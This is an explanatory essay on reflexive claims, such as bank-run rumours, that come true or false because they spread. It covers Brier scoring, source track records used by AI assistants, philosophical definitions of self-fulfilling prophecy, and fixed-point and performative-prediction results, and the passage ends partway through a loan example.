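# Claims That Come True or False Because They Are Spread, and What They Do to Track Records

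## Claims, track records and models that repeat their sources

A reflexive claim is a statement whose spread changes the chance that it turns out true. The standard example is a rumour that a bank is failing. Customers who believe it withdraw their money, and if enough of them do so, the bank fails even if it was sound before. Spread can also make a claim false, as when a warning of empty shelves prompts the delivery that fills them. Reflexive claims matter for AI because assistants such as ChatGPT now pick sources on behalf of more than a billion people, and one attractive way to pick them is to check whether a source's earlier claims came true.

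In May 2019 a WhatsApp message went round London telling anyone with an account or a safe deposit box at Metro Bank to empty it, because the bank was facing "a lot of financial difficulties". Euromoney's *WhatsApp pours fuel on Metro Bank’s PR fire* describes further rumours that the bank would not open on Monday 13 May and that customers would lose any valuables they had not collected by the weekend. Staff at the Harrow branch were baffled when people queued out of the door on the Saturday, and one told Business Insider that customers were panicking over nothing. Photographs of the queues on Twitter spread the alarm further. By the end of the weekend hundreds had queued at branches in west London, according to The Independent's *Metro Bank says customers’ money safe after WhatsApp rumour sparks panic*, and the bank had publicly denied the rumours. Its shares then fell more than 7% in early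 trading, to a record low of 492p, a figure The Week's *Metro Bank* took from the newspaper City A.M.

Metro Bank did have troubles. MoneySavingExpert (2019) reported that its first-quarter profits had dropped from £10 million to £6.9 million and that it was trying to raise £350 million from investors. Which? (2019) put the quarter's profit at £4.3 million, half that of a year earlier. The figures differ, but both show a clear fall. On Friday 17 May, however, the bank confirmed that it had raised £375 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, said it was profitable and had enough capital and ready money to serve its customers. The rumour of a closure was false, but the vaguer rumour of "difficulties" is harder to mark as true or false.

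### Claims and how they resolve

From here on, a *claim* is a statement by a source that someone can later check, such as a forecast, warning or rumour. A *resolution* is the finding, by a stated rule, that the claim was true or false.

Whether the Metro Bank messages can be checked depends on their wording. "The bank will not open on Monday 13 May" gives a date and an observable event, so anyone outside a branch that morning could check it. "A lot of financial difficulties" gives neither, so a defender of the message could cite the falling profits, a critic could cite the regulator's statement, and they couldn't settle the dispute without a rule agreed beforehand. Business Insider found another version, in which the bank "may be shut down or going bankrupt", which is compatible with any outcome because of the word "may".

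Some recent rumours in Nigeria gave specific dates, which made them easy to check. Posts on Facebook and WhatsApp in late July 2026 said that Access Bank would cease operations from 23 September and advised customers to close their accounts and withdraw their money, according to ThisDay's *Two Women Arraigned Over Alleged False Access Bank Shutdown Rumour* (2026). The bank replied on 30 July that it was financially strong and that all its services were running, according to Nairametrics' *Access Bank dismisses shutdown rumour, vows to track those behind it* (2026). Police later charged two women over the posts; both pleaded not guilty, and the charges remain unproven. The court has to consider what the defendants knew and intended, but the claim itself can be resolved by checking whether the bank was operating on and after 23 September. A similar notice said that the payments company OPay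 would suspend its services on 1 September, and Oparada (2026), in *Access Bank shutdown rumour*, reported after that day that the notice was false.

Even a dated claim can be ambiguous. Whoever scores the claim has to decide before 23 September whether the bank's app going down for an hour that day would count as having "ceased operations", because afterwards everyone will know which answer suits them.

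### Scoring a source

A source's *track record* is the list of its resolved claims, with a score that sums up how well they did. When claims come with probabilities, the usual score is the one that the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. The *Brier score* is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

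Brier score = (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose one source had put the chance of Metro Bank staying shut on 13 May at 90%, and another had put it at 10%. The rumour was false, so y = 0, and the sources score 0.81 and 0.01. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so 0.25 is a useful score to beat. The score for a whole record is the average of the scores for each question. A newsletter that gave 90% and 70% to two events that happened, and 60% and 20% to two that did not, scores 0.01, 0.09, 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.125.

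Most rumours come without a probability. A scorer can treat a flat claim such as "the bank will not open" as p = 1, as long as they treat flat denials the same way. If the bank then opens, the claim gets the worst possible score, which is 1.

A source is *calibrated* if events to which it gives probability p happen a share p of the time. If it gives fifty claims an 80% probability and forty come true, it is calibrated at that level; if only thirty come true, it is overconfident. But calibration alone is a weak test. If ten of twenty events happen, a source that says 50% each time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the events that happen from those that don't. Another source says 90% for ten of the events, of which nine happen, and 10% for the other ten, of which one happens. It is also perfectly calibrated, but its average Brier score is better, at 0.09 against 0.25 for the first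 source.

A forecaster also cannot improve her expected Brier score by exaggerating. Suppose she believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she announces 70%, she expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she announces 90%, the expected score worsens to 0.25, and at 100% it is 0.30. In general, announcing q while believing p adds (q − p)² to the expected score, so she does best to announce what she believes. A score with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. Some sensible-looking scores lack it. If she were scored on the gap between forecast and outcome without squaring it, she would expect 0.42 for an honest 70% and 0.30 for a false 100%, so she would do best to exaggerate. The Brier score is guaranteed to reward honesty only when the forecast cannot affect the outcome, which is a safe assumption for tomorrow's rain.

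A *trust rating* is the weight that a model or a community gives to a source, here based on its track record. There are many ways to calculate a rating from a record, and any reasonable one has to allow for short records. A simple rule for yes-or-no claims adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. A source with three claims, all true, then gets (3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.80, while a source with 45 true claims out of 50 gets a higher rating despite its five mistakes, 46 / 52, or about 0.88.

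### How an assistant picks what to repeat

Part of what an AI assistant repeats comes from its training. A language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, and a claim that appears in thousands of them generally influences the model more than a claim that appears in one. Training does not select a source for a particular answer, and the model often cannot identify where a claim came from.

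AI assistants answer questions about recent matters by searching the web. The software turns the user's question into one or more queries, and a search engine returns candidate pages. A ranking program orders them by how closely their text fits the query and by signs of quality such as freshness, the number of other sites that link to the page, and the publisher's standing. The model then reads a few of the top pages, writes an answer from them, and usually adds citations. Companies do not publish the exact ranking weights, but a trust rating could affect several steps: which sites are indexed, how pages are ranked, how the model handles conflicting pages, and whether the answer names the source.

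Each of these choices affects *exposure*, meaning how many people a claim reaches and how prominently. *Amplification* is the extra exposure a claim gets because a model repeats, ranks or cites it. If 2,000 people would have read a post anyway and another 50,000 see its claim in an assistant's answers, the amplification is 50,000 people. A claim in the opening sentence of an answer has more exposure than the same claim behind a link at the bottom. A denial can also add exposure. Some Metro Bank customers presumably first learnt of the rumour from somebody telling them it was false.

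A claim that these models repeat could reach a very large number of people. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, gives a figure of 1.2 billion weekly users. Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, gave the same number for ChatGPT on stage that day. A month later Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company Alphabet, said the Gemini app had 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Google's search engine reaches even more people. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* cites Google's figures of more than 1 billion monthly users for AI Mode, its conversational form of search, and more than 2.5 billion for AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries shown with search results.

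All of these numbers come from the companies themselves. They cover different periods, and many people use several of the products, so adding them up would mean little. They also don't measure how many users ask about the news; many want help with an essay or some code. However, OpenAI wrote in an earlier post, when it counted 900 million weekly users, that search usage in ChatGPT had nearly tripled in a year. If one in ten thousand of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users asked in a given week whether a certain bank was safe, 120,000 people would get an answer, compared with the hundreds who queued at Metro Bank, and many of those answers might rest on the same few pages.

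### Why trust should rest on outcomes

A model needs some basis for preferring one source to another, and popularity is the easiest to measure, by counting links, clicks, followers and citations. These counts carry some information, because people tend to return to sources they found useful.

A widely used assistant can make a source more popular by citing it. Suppose it cites a small financial newsletter in a million answers. Some readers will subscribe, some will link to it, and other writers will start quoting it. The newsletter becomes more popular without becoming more accurate, and if its rating depends on popularity, it will then be cited even more. Agreement between sources is also weak evidence of accuracy, because fifty websites may agree only because they copied the same WhatsApp message. Credentials are harder for a model to inflate, but they favour established sources, including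 those with an obvious interest in what they say, such as a bank's press office.

Resolved claims seem to solve this problem, because they tie a source's rating to something outside the model. Even if a model makes a source popular by repeating it, that should not make the source's claims more accurate. If an assistant repeats a forecast of rain in Leeds to every user, the forecast will score no better. An unknown blog with sixty well-scored claims can overtake a famous newspaper with a worse record, and a source that relies on an old reputation will lose it as its new claims resolve.

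Judging sources by their track records has real drawbacks. Claims take time to resolve, and much of what people want from a source, such as an explanation of how deposit insurance works, never resolves in this way. A source can pad its record with easy claims, such as a weekly announcement that every large bank will open on Monday, which is almost always correct but almost never useful. A source can also look good by luck. One that guesses on ten even-odds questions has about a 5.5% chance of getting eight or more right, so about 55 out of a thousand such sources would look impressive. Scorekeepers can reduce most of these problems, for instance by comparing sources on the same questions and by waiting for longer records, since a guesser will almost never get eighty out of a hundred right.

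Judging sources by their track records depends on the assumption that exposure does not affect outcomes, so a claim must have the same probability of coming true whether ten people read it or ten million. Longer records do not help if this assumption is false. It holds for forecasts of rain but not for forecasts of bank failure, because a bank lends out or invests most of its deposits and cannot repay everyone if a widely read forecast leads them to withdraw on the same day. When a claim is reflexive in this way, a model that repeats it can help make the source right.

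Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing this month if no rumour spreads, and a 30% chance if a million depositors read that it is in danger. One source puts the risk of failure at 30%, another at 2%. If hardly anyone reads the alarming forecast, its expected Brier score is about 0.10 and the calmer forecast's is about 0.02, where lower is better. If an assistant repeats the alarming forecast to the million depositors, the expected scores become 0.21 and 0.29, so the alarming source now has the better score, even though neither source knows any more about the bank than before.

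## What makes a claim depend on its own spread

In the last example, an assistant's answers raised a bank's risk of failing from 2% to 30%. We know the claim is reflexive because the example gives both figures. Nobody has both figures for a real bank, because a given rumour either spreads or doesn't, and only one of those outcomes can be observed. Sociologists and philosophers have argued since the 1940s about which claims depend on their own spread, and their definitions conflict on cases that a scorekeeper has to decide.

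### Merton's false rumour

The usual name for the phenomenon comes from a sociology paper, Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which describes an imaginary bank that is flourishing in 1932. Two dozen factory workers hear a rumour that the bank is insolvent and queue to withdraw their money. The queue alarms other depositors, who join it, and within two days the bank fails.

Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that leads people to behave in a new way, which makes the false idea true. In a footnote he named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", but left it aside. Similarly, a reflexive claim is *self-fulfilling* if spreading it makes it more likely to be true, and *self-defeating* if spreading it makes it less likely. Merton also noticed that whoever started the rumour can point to the closed bank as proof that he was right from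 the beginning, although the bank was sound until people believed him.

Requiring a self-fulfilling claim to start out false works for "the bank is insolvent" but not for "the bank will fail by June", which nobody can mark as true or false in March. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, gives a harder case, in which police who expect a crowd to be violent attack it and the crowd fights back. It's hard to say what it would mean for the crowd to have been peaceable beforehand. Biggs asks instead whether the crowd would have dispersed quietly if the police had held back. If so, the expectation was self-fulfilling, whatever the crowd's mood at the start.

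Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved mistakenly think their belief reflected the facts, when it actually produced them. This rules out conventions such as driving on the left, since British drivers know they do it because everyone else does. The requirement is sensible for a sociologist who wants to study mistakes, but too narrow for anyone scoring sources. A depositor may know that her bank is sound and still queue to withdraw her money because she expects others to. The rumour still comes true, and its author gets the same credit.

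### From beliefs to publication

Philosophers of science took up the question in the 1960s, shifting the focus from beliefs to published predictions. Roger Buck's 1963 paper gives the example of an economist who predicts a glut of wheat. Growers read the forecast and plant something else, so the glut never comes. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, lists the four conditions in Buck's definition. First, the prediction's truth must depend on whether it was public or private. Second, whether it was public or private must be a necessary cause of the relevant beliefs. Third, people must believe the prediction and act on it, or it must be true that they would have done so had they heard it. Fourth, something about the publication or its effects must be abnormal, or at least unexpected.

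Buck's comparison between making a claim public and keeping it private removes the need for an initially false belief. It requires a judgement about the *unexposed outcome*, which is what would have happened had the claim not spread. Buck's fourth condition is less convincing. If a newsletter's warnings caused a run every time, everyone would come to expect the run, and the warnings would stop counting as reflexive even though their effect was now most reliable. Grünbaum's *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper “Reflexive Predictions”* (1963) nevertheless praised the distinction between normal and abnormal conditions as perceptive and sound.

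Buck and Grünbaum disagreed about whether the effect needs people. Merton had said that it does, since predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't alter its orbit. In 1956 Grünbaum offered a counterexample in which a computer predicts that a missile will miss its target, the missile receives a correction, and it hits. Buck objected that the missile obeys orders and doesn't act on beliefs. Grünbaum answered that his example was aimed at Merton, and Buck concluded that they were talking past each other. Harel agrees, because each man's definition had already settled the answer. A scorekeeper can side with Grünbaum without deciding whether missiles have beliefs, since the forecast of a miss resolves false only because the correction reached the missile.

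In 1973 George Romanos proposed a simpler definition, under which a prediction is reflexive if its "formulation/dissemination style" is a causal factor in its coming true or false. Formulation includes the prediction's language, and dissemination covers the channel, such as television or word of mouth. The definition leaves out beliefs, people and surprise, and most later philosophers adopted some version of it.

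Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, found two faults in it. The first concerns whether a prediction has to be stated. When a school puts a new pupil into the reading group for poor performers, everyone who knows what the group is for is led to expect that she will do badly, though nobody has said so. Kopec therefore treats a prediction as the content that people take in, however they get it. On this view, the photographs of queues outside Metro Bank helped to spread the rumour even where the caption didn't mention the bank's finances.

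The other fault is in the phrase "causal factor", which Romanos explained as meaning that publication must be enough, in the circumstances, to bring the event about. A rumour that a bank will fail might be enough to break it this week, even if bad loans would soon have destroyed it anyway. The rumour passes Romanos's test, although its spread made no difference to whether it came true.

### Switching the outcome or shifting the odds

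Kopec fixes this by comparing what happens if a prediction is spread with what happens if it isn't. He calls a prediction *strongly reflexive* if spreading it is enough to switch it from false to true, or from true to false. This definition excludes the prediction about the bank that was doomed anyway, but it also excludes almost every other prediction, as he shows with an election.

Smith and Jones are running for president. Among voters who have made up their minds, Smith leads by nine votes. Ten others will each toss a coin to decide. If an analyst who thinks Jones will win keeps quiet, Jones wins only if all ten vote for him, a chance of 1 in 1,024. If she announces her prediction on television, 18 people who had not planned to vote will vote for Jones to join what they think is the winning side. He then leads by nine and loses only if all ten coin-tossers vote for Smith, so his chance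 of winning is 1,023 in 1,024.

The broadcast has turned a near-certain defeat into a near-certain victory, but the prediction is not strongly reflexive, because the coins could still have produced the same winner with or without it. Kopec's wider category deals with this. A prediction is *weakly reflexive* if spreading it changes the probability of the predicted event. Write p₀ for the probability that the claim comes true if it doesn't spread, and p₁ for the probability if it does:

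effect of spread = p₁ − p₀

The claim is self-fulfilling if the effect is positive and self-defeating if it is negative. In the election, the effect is 1,022/1,024, or about 0.998. "Weakly" describes the kind of test, not the size of the effect. Strongly reflexive claims are the extreme cases, in which the probability goes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Kopec also argues that spreading a prediction changes what we can infer from its success about the theory behind it.

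The probabilities also better describe the bank that would have failed anyway. If its chance of failing this year was 95% and the rumour raised it to 97%, the claim was reflexive, but only by 0.02. The rumour can have a larger effect on a claim about when the bank will fail. Suppose the bank was certain to fail in June and the rumour brought the failure forward to March. The rumour then made "The bank will fail by the end of March" true, while "The bank will fail this year" would have been true without it.

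Lowe (2018), in *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science*, objects that all these definitions, from Merton's to Kopec's, depend on whether a prediction is literally true. His example comes from experiments in which people could give some of their resources to a shared fund. One economic theory predicts that selfish people will give nothing. Most groups gave between 40% and 60%, but economics graduate students gave about 20%. Researchers still dispute whether the theory had changed the students or economics attracts selfish people. Lowe simplifies the case by supposing that participants who are told about the prediction give 20%, while the others give 50%. The prediction of zero is false for both groups, and telling participants about it barely changes its chance of being exactly true, but it clearly brings their contributions closer to zero.

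Lowe is right about forecasts of quantities. A scorer who measures how far a forecast missed would find an error of 50 percentage points among people who hadn't heard of the theory and 20 among people who had, so the theory would score better in the second group. For such forecasts, one should compare the expected score when the forecast is spread with the expected score when it isn't. For yes-or-no claims, Kopec's comparison of probabilities is enough.

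### Whether anyone has to believe it

Harel rejects every account from Romanos to Kopec as too broad for his purpose, and gives two odd examples. In the first, a scientist predicts how many newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear in a given period. His number would have been too high, but he is well known, so editors run stories about the prediction, with no opinion on whether it is right, and those stories make up the difference. In the second, a scholar predicts how many papers will appear in certain open journals. The total would have been one short, but he publishes the prediction as a paper in one of those journals, which makes the number correct.

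Harel considers people's reactions to believing a prediction essential, and nobody in these examples reacted to such a belief. By his own definition, a theory that makes a series of predictions about the same quantity is self-defeating if an earlier prediction was true, people then came to believe a later one, and their reaction to that belief was enough to make the later prediction false. He says that scientists need not speculate about what would have happened otherwise, because both predictions can be checked.

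This advice is useful for a long series of wheat forecasts, but it only partly avoids the problem. If the forecasts were right for five years and wrong in the sixth, a drought might be to blame. Harel's definition excludes the drought only by requiring that the growers' reaction caused the error, and to decide whether it did, we again have to ask what the growers would have done without the forecast. The advice doesn't help with a single rumour about a bank, because there is no earlier prediction to compare it with.

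Both of his examples should count for track records, because each prediction scores better than it would have if unpublished, whatever the editors believed. But Harel is right that a prediction is reflexive only in relation to people who react to it. A warning about a Nigerian bank might start a run if the bank's depositors read it, but do nothing if only Norwegian pensioners do. The effect p₁ − p₀ therefore depends on the audience and the amount of exposure as well as the claim.

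The subject of the claim matters less than Merton thought. Harel imagines a physicist who correctly judges that no existing technology can stop an asteroid and predicts that it will hit the Earth in 100 days. An engineer reads the warning and invents a technology that can stop it, so the prediction turns out false. The forecast comes from physics, like one about Halley's comet, but someone who hears this one can change the outcome.

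### Insolvent now or failing later

"The bank will fail" is a claim about the future, so its spread has time to make it true. If someone says on Monday that the bank is insolvent, nothing depositors do on Tuesday can change whether that was true when it was said. In practice, though, being about the present protects a claim from the effects of its own spread less than one might hope.

A bank is *insolvent* if its assets are worth less than it owes. It is *illiquid* if it cannot find enough cash to pay the people who want their money now, whatever its assets are worth. Suppose a bank owes its depositors £100 million and holds £10 million in cash and £95 million in loans. It is solvent, with £5 million to spare. On Monday a rumour spreads that it is insolvent, and depositors ask for £40 million. The bank pays the first £10 million from its cash and has to sell loans to raise the other £30 million.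 It could get full value for them in a few months, but buyers who know it's desperate offer 80p in the pound, so it has to sell £37.5 million of loans. By Friday it owes £60 million and has £57.5 million left, so it is now insolvent. With these figures, any price below about 86p in the pound would have made it insolvent.

The rumour was false on Monday, when the bank was solvent by £5 million, but someone who opens the books on Friday will find the bank insolvent and may well mark the source right. The resolution rule must therefore specify which day counts. It must also specify how to value loans, because if it uses the price they would fetch in a quick sale, even the loans that the bank has kept will be valued lower. A newsletter that repeats "the bank is insolvent" on Friday is making a new claim, which is true.

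Reassurance can work the same way. In the 2026 preprint *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?*, Ortmann describes an economist who privately doubts that a bank is stable but tells its clients that it is. If they believe him and leave their money there, what he told them may turn out to be true.

### Warnings, and sources that act

Many warnings leave out a condition. Harel recalls that scientists once expected the snow leopard to die out soon. Governments and other organisations took steps to protect it, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature declared that it was no longer endangered. Harel counts this as a clear self-defeating prediction. He is right if the scientists meant that the animal would die out whatever anyone did. But they may have meant that it would die out unless people acted. In that case, because people did act, the condition wasn't met and the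 claim can't be judged true or false.

Ortmann makes a similar point about doctors. Telling a patient that he will live longer if he exercises may persuade him to exercise, but it doesn't change the link between exercise and health, so the conditional claim isn't reflexive. Other conditional claims may be reflexive. For example, whether "If the government orders people to keep apart, infections will halve" is true depends on how many people comply, which may depend on how frightening the published projections were.

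If a warning holds only when people don't act on it, the source has to state that condition when it makes the claim. A scorer who adds "unless we act" after the event can excuse every failed warning, while one who never allows the condition will count warnings that worked as errors.

Sometimes a source makes its claim true by its own actions. Suppose the owner of a newsletter predicts that a small bank will fail, then makes it fail by withdrawing £30 million of his own money. If he would have done this without publishing a word, p₀ and p₁ are the same. The claim's spread did not cause the failure, so hiding the newsletter would not have saved the bank. If he needed frightened readers to withdraw their money too, the claim was reflexive. His record deserves suspicion in both cases, but an assistant that stops repeating him can help prevent the failure only in the second.

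A prediction can also be self-defeating because its readers want it to fail. In another of Harel's examples, wheat growers resent the price that a government economist has set. They grow less than he predicted, at some cost to themselves, so that he looks incompetent and the minister raises the price.

### Similar things that are not reflexive claims

Scholars had been using one word, "performativity", for many of the ways a statement can change things, so Ortmann sorts them. A statement is *generically* performative if it has any effect at all, as almost every statement does. An agency's announcement that certain dioxins cause cancer may change people's behaviour, but it doesn't change how dangerous the dioxins are. A statement is *reflexively* performative if it changes the thing it describes in a way that bears on the statement's accuracy, as "the bank is unstable" can. It is *constitutively*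 performative if saying it creates the thing it is about, as "I resign!" does.

To apply this, one has to know what a statement describes, which isn't always obvious. In the 1970s options traders adopted a formula for the price of an option, a contract to buy or sell a share later at an agreed price. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues that actual prices then moved towards the formula's prices. If the formula is read as describing the market, it was partly self-fulfilling. But Ortmann points out that one can also read it as advice on what price would be rational under certain assumptions. The quality of that advice doesn't depend on whether anybody trades on it.

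Reflexive claims differ from self-referring sentences. "This statement is false" is a puzzle even if nobody reads it, but a bank rumour does harm only through its effect on the people it reaches. Stenner (1963), in *Paradox, Prediction and Self-Vitiating Hypotheses*, likewise concluded that the difficulties with reflexive predictions are empirical and that a fuller theory might resolve them. A claim can be both self-referring and reflexive, for example "a million people will read this message".

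People also confuse reflexive claims with Goodhart's law. The law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If a ministry judges hospitals by how many patients they see within four hours, staff may rush the easy cases and neglect the rest, even if nobody has predicted anything. The law does apply to track records, since a source that knows how a model rates it has a reason to pad its record with easy claims.

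The last confusion, which Biggs insists on avoiding, is between changing an outcome and changing somebody's opinion of it. A prediction that a pupil is gifted fulfils itself if it leads her teacher to teach her better and she learns more, but not if the teacher only gives the same essay a higher mark. Similarly, a fact-checker who has read about Metro Bank's "financial difficulties" in forty places may mark that vague rumour as true, though the repetition hasn't affected the bank's finances. That doesn't make the rumour reflexive, and a clearer resolution rule or a less impressionable fact-checker would solve the problem. Neither would help with a claim such as "the jury will give this film first prize", because the jurors' opinion is the outcome.

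## When an announced forecast can still be right

A forecaster who expects readers to react to her forecast can try to adjust for their reaction before she publishes. But readers will then react to the adjusted forecast, so she has to adjust again. Morgenstern (1928), in *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("economic forecasting"), argued that economists cannot escape this loop. Any economic forecast published with enough authority would change what people did and would therefore be wrong, however good its statistics. He illustrated the problem with Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty by train. Holmes should get off early if Moriarty expects him at the terminus in Dover, but he should stay on to Dover if Moriarty expects him to get off early, and the reasoning has no obvious stopping point.

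In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani and, in a separate paper, Herbert Simon proved that there is a forecast that will still be correct after people react to it, as long as a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani considered price forecasts in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Simon considered election forecasts, to which voters may react by joining the leading side or helping the trailing one.

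### A line across a square

The *response function* f gives the real probability of an event, f(p), after someone announces probability p. It covers every possible announcement, not just whether a claim spreads, because depositors who read that a bank run has a 10% chance will behave differently from depositors who read 90%. A *fixed point* is an announced probability that is still correct after the announcement, so that f(p) = p.

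*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, explains the 1954 proof with a pencil and a square. The announced probability runs along the bottom of the square and the real probability runs up the side, both from 0 to 1. A dashed diagonal joins the bottom left corner to the top right, and an announcement is correct wherever the response function touches it. You draw the function by moving the pencil from any point on the left edge, which is on or above the diagonal, to any point on the right edge, which is on or below it. You can't do this without touching the diagonal unless you lift the pencil.

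The difference f(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1, so if f is continuous, f(p) = p for some p from 0 to 1. For forecasts made of several numbers, such as the vote shares of five parties, Brouwer's fixed point theorem likewise guarantees such a p when f is continuous.

If the response jumps, there may be no fixed point. Suppose a regulator rescues any bank whose announced risk of failure is above 50%. A rescued bank has a 10% chance of failing and any other endangered bank has a 70% chance:

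f(p) = 0.7 if p ≤ 0.5, and f(p) = 0.1 if p > 0.5

If a forecaster announces a 70% risk, she triggers the rescue and the real risk drops to 10%. If she announces 10%, there is no rescue and the risk is 70%. No other number can be right either, because the risk is always either 70% or 10%. Such cut-offs are common. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives the example of school counsellors, who often give pupils extra attention based on whether a predicted probability is below a fixed threshold. Holmes has the same kind of all-or-nothing choice, which is why a correct forecast seems impossible in Morgenstern's example.

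Only a downward jump can leave no forecast correct, since an upward jump cannot take the line from above the diagonal to below it. If a higher announced risk never lowers the real risk, some forecast must be correct, even if depositors all panic at the same threshold. If the jumps are small, some forecast will still be nearly right, so Simon's argument holds approximately even though votes are whole numbers and vote shares never change continuously. For example, if 1,000 voters change their minds one at a time as the forecast rises, each jump is a tenth of a percentage point, and some forecast will be right to within that margin.

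### A jammed bridge

A forecast can make an event less likely and still be correct. Suppose a traffic app announces the probability p that a bridge will be jammed on a holiday morning, and some drivers stay away when p is high:

f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p

If the app announces 80%, so many drivers avoid the bridge that the real chance is 32%. If it announces 32%, too few avoid it, and the real chance is 60.8%. An announced chance of p produces a real chance of 0.8 − 0.6p, so the forecast is right when p = 0.8 − 0.6p, which gives p = 0.5, or 50%. This is the only solution, because the real chance falls as the announced chance rises, and the two can be equal at only one value.

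The app's developers could find this number without knowing the formula by always announcing the frequency of jams that followed their previous announcement. Starting from 80%, they would announce 32%, 60.8%, 43.5%, 53.9% and 47.7%. Each announcement would be 0.6 times as far from 50% as the last, and on the opposite side. If drivers reacted more strongly, so that f(p) = 1 − p, then 50% would still be correct, but the developers would alternate between 80% and 20% forever.

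Grunberg and Modigliani thought that once a forecaster could predict correctly in private, publishing the prediction added no major difficulty. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that their forecaster has to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe her. In the bridge example, if only half of the drivers who would have reacted believe the app, the response function becomes 0.8 − 0.3p and the fixed point moves to about 61.5%. If the app still announces 50%, jams will occur 65% of the time.

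Palacio-Vera also describes Rothschild's 1964 model of a farm produce market. With a perfect public forecast, price swings shrink until the price settles, but with an imperfect one the price never reaches equilibrium. Even perfect knowledge of the economy may not be enough to produce a correct public forecast. According to *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980), a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy. The 1954 result refutes the claim that a correct public forecast is impossible in principle, but it doesn't help much in finding one.

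### Three correct forecasts for one bank

With a self-fulfilling response there can be several correct forecasts, and the forecaster's choice between them partly determines what happens. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the response function is

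f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The product of the three brackets is 0 when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so all three are fixed points. If the newspaper announces a 10%, 60% or 90% risk of a run, the real risk equals the announced one. For other announcements, the sign of the product determines whether the real risk is higher or lower than announced. For example, the real risk is 24.6% after an announcement of 30%, and 82.1% after an announcement of 80%.

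Suppose the newspaper covers many similar banks and each month sets its forecast to the frequency of runs that followed the previous forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues give a reason to expect this. If a forecaster is scored by a proper scoring rule and treats readers' latest response as fixed, her best next announcement is f(p). The table shows how the forecast changes from two starting points.

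| Number of revisions | Starting at 50% | Starting at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| 1 | 47.6% | 71.8% |
| 2 | 44.6% | 73.8% |
| 4 | 36.7% | 78.1% |
| 6 | 26.3% | 82.4% |
| 8 | 16.6% | 85.8% |
| 10 | 11.6% | 88.0% |
| 12 | 10.3% | 89.1% |

Every starting point below 60% leads to 10%, and every one above it leads to 90%. This is because each revision multiplies a small error near a fixed point by roughly the slope of f there. The slope is 0.4 at 10% and 0.64 at 90%, so errors shrink, but it is 1.225 at 60%, so errors grow. An announcement of exactly 60% would be correct, but a newspaper that began at 59% would drift down to 10%. If the absolute value of the slope never exceeded some constant below 1, there would be a single fixed point, and the revisions would converge to it from any starting point.

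Suppose two countries have identical banks and depositors, and each has one newspaper that everybody reads. One newspaper announces a 10% risk of a run for each of 100 banks, and about 10 have runs. The other announces 90%, and about 90 have runs. Both newspapers are perfectly calibrated and have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, even though their forecasts caused the entire difference in the number of runs.

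Palacio-Vera calls people "hermits" if they do the opposite of what they expect most people to do, and "trackers" if they do the same as they expect others to do. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect others to use it are hermits, and depositors in a run are trackers. He finds that if everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one is not. The forecaster may not know what depositors would have done without her forecast, but she can be right about what they will do after reading it, provided they believe it.

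### Models that change their own data

Lenders and websites usually use a model to make a separate prediction for each customer, rather than publish a single forecast, and then retrain the model on what the customers do. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea of a response function to this setting and founded the branch of machine learning of the same name. In its opening example, a lender charges an applicant a high interest rate because a model predicts that he is likely to default, and the high rate makes default more likely.

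Write θ for the settings of the model. The *distribution map* D takes each choice of θ to the data that would result from using that model, written D(θ). Here "data" includes the applicants' characteristics as well as their repayments, since people may change their behaviour to get a better prediction. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = expected loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

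The loss can be any measure of error, such as the Brier score. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that its own use produces. Retraining a stable model on that data leaves it unchanged, so stability is the counterpart of a fixed point.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the two can differ, and their example can be restated as a loan problem. A lender has a risky group of borrowers and a safe group. Before the model affects anyone, 70% of the risky group and 30% of the safe group default. The model predicts default rates of 0.5 + θ for the risky group and 0.5 − θ for the safe group. The lender sets interest rates by these predictions, which pushes the groups further apart, so the actual default rates become 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ.

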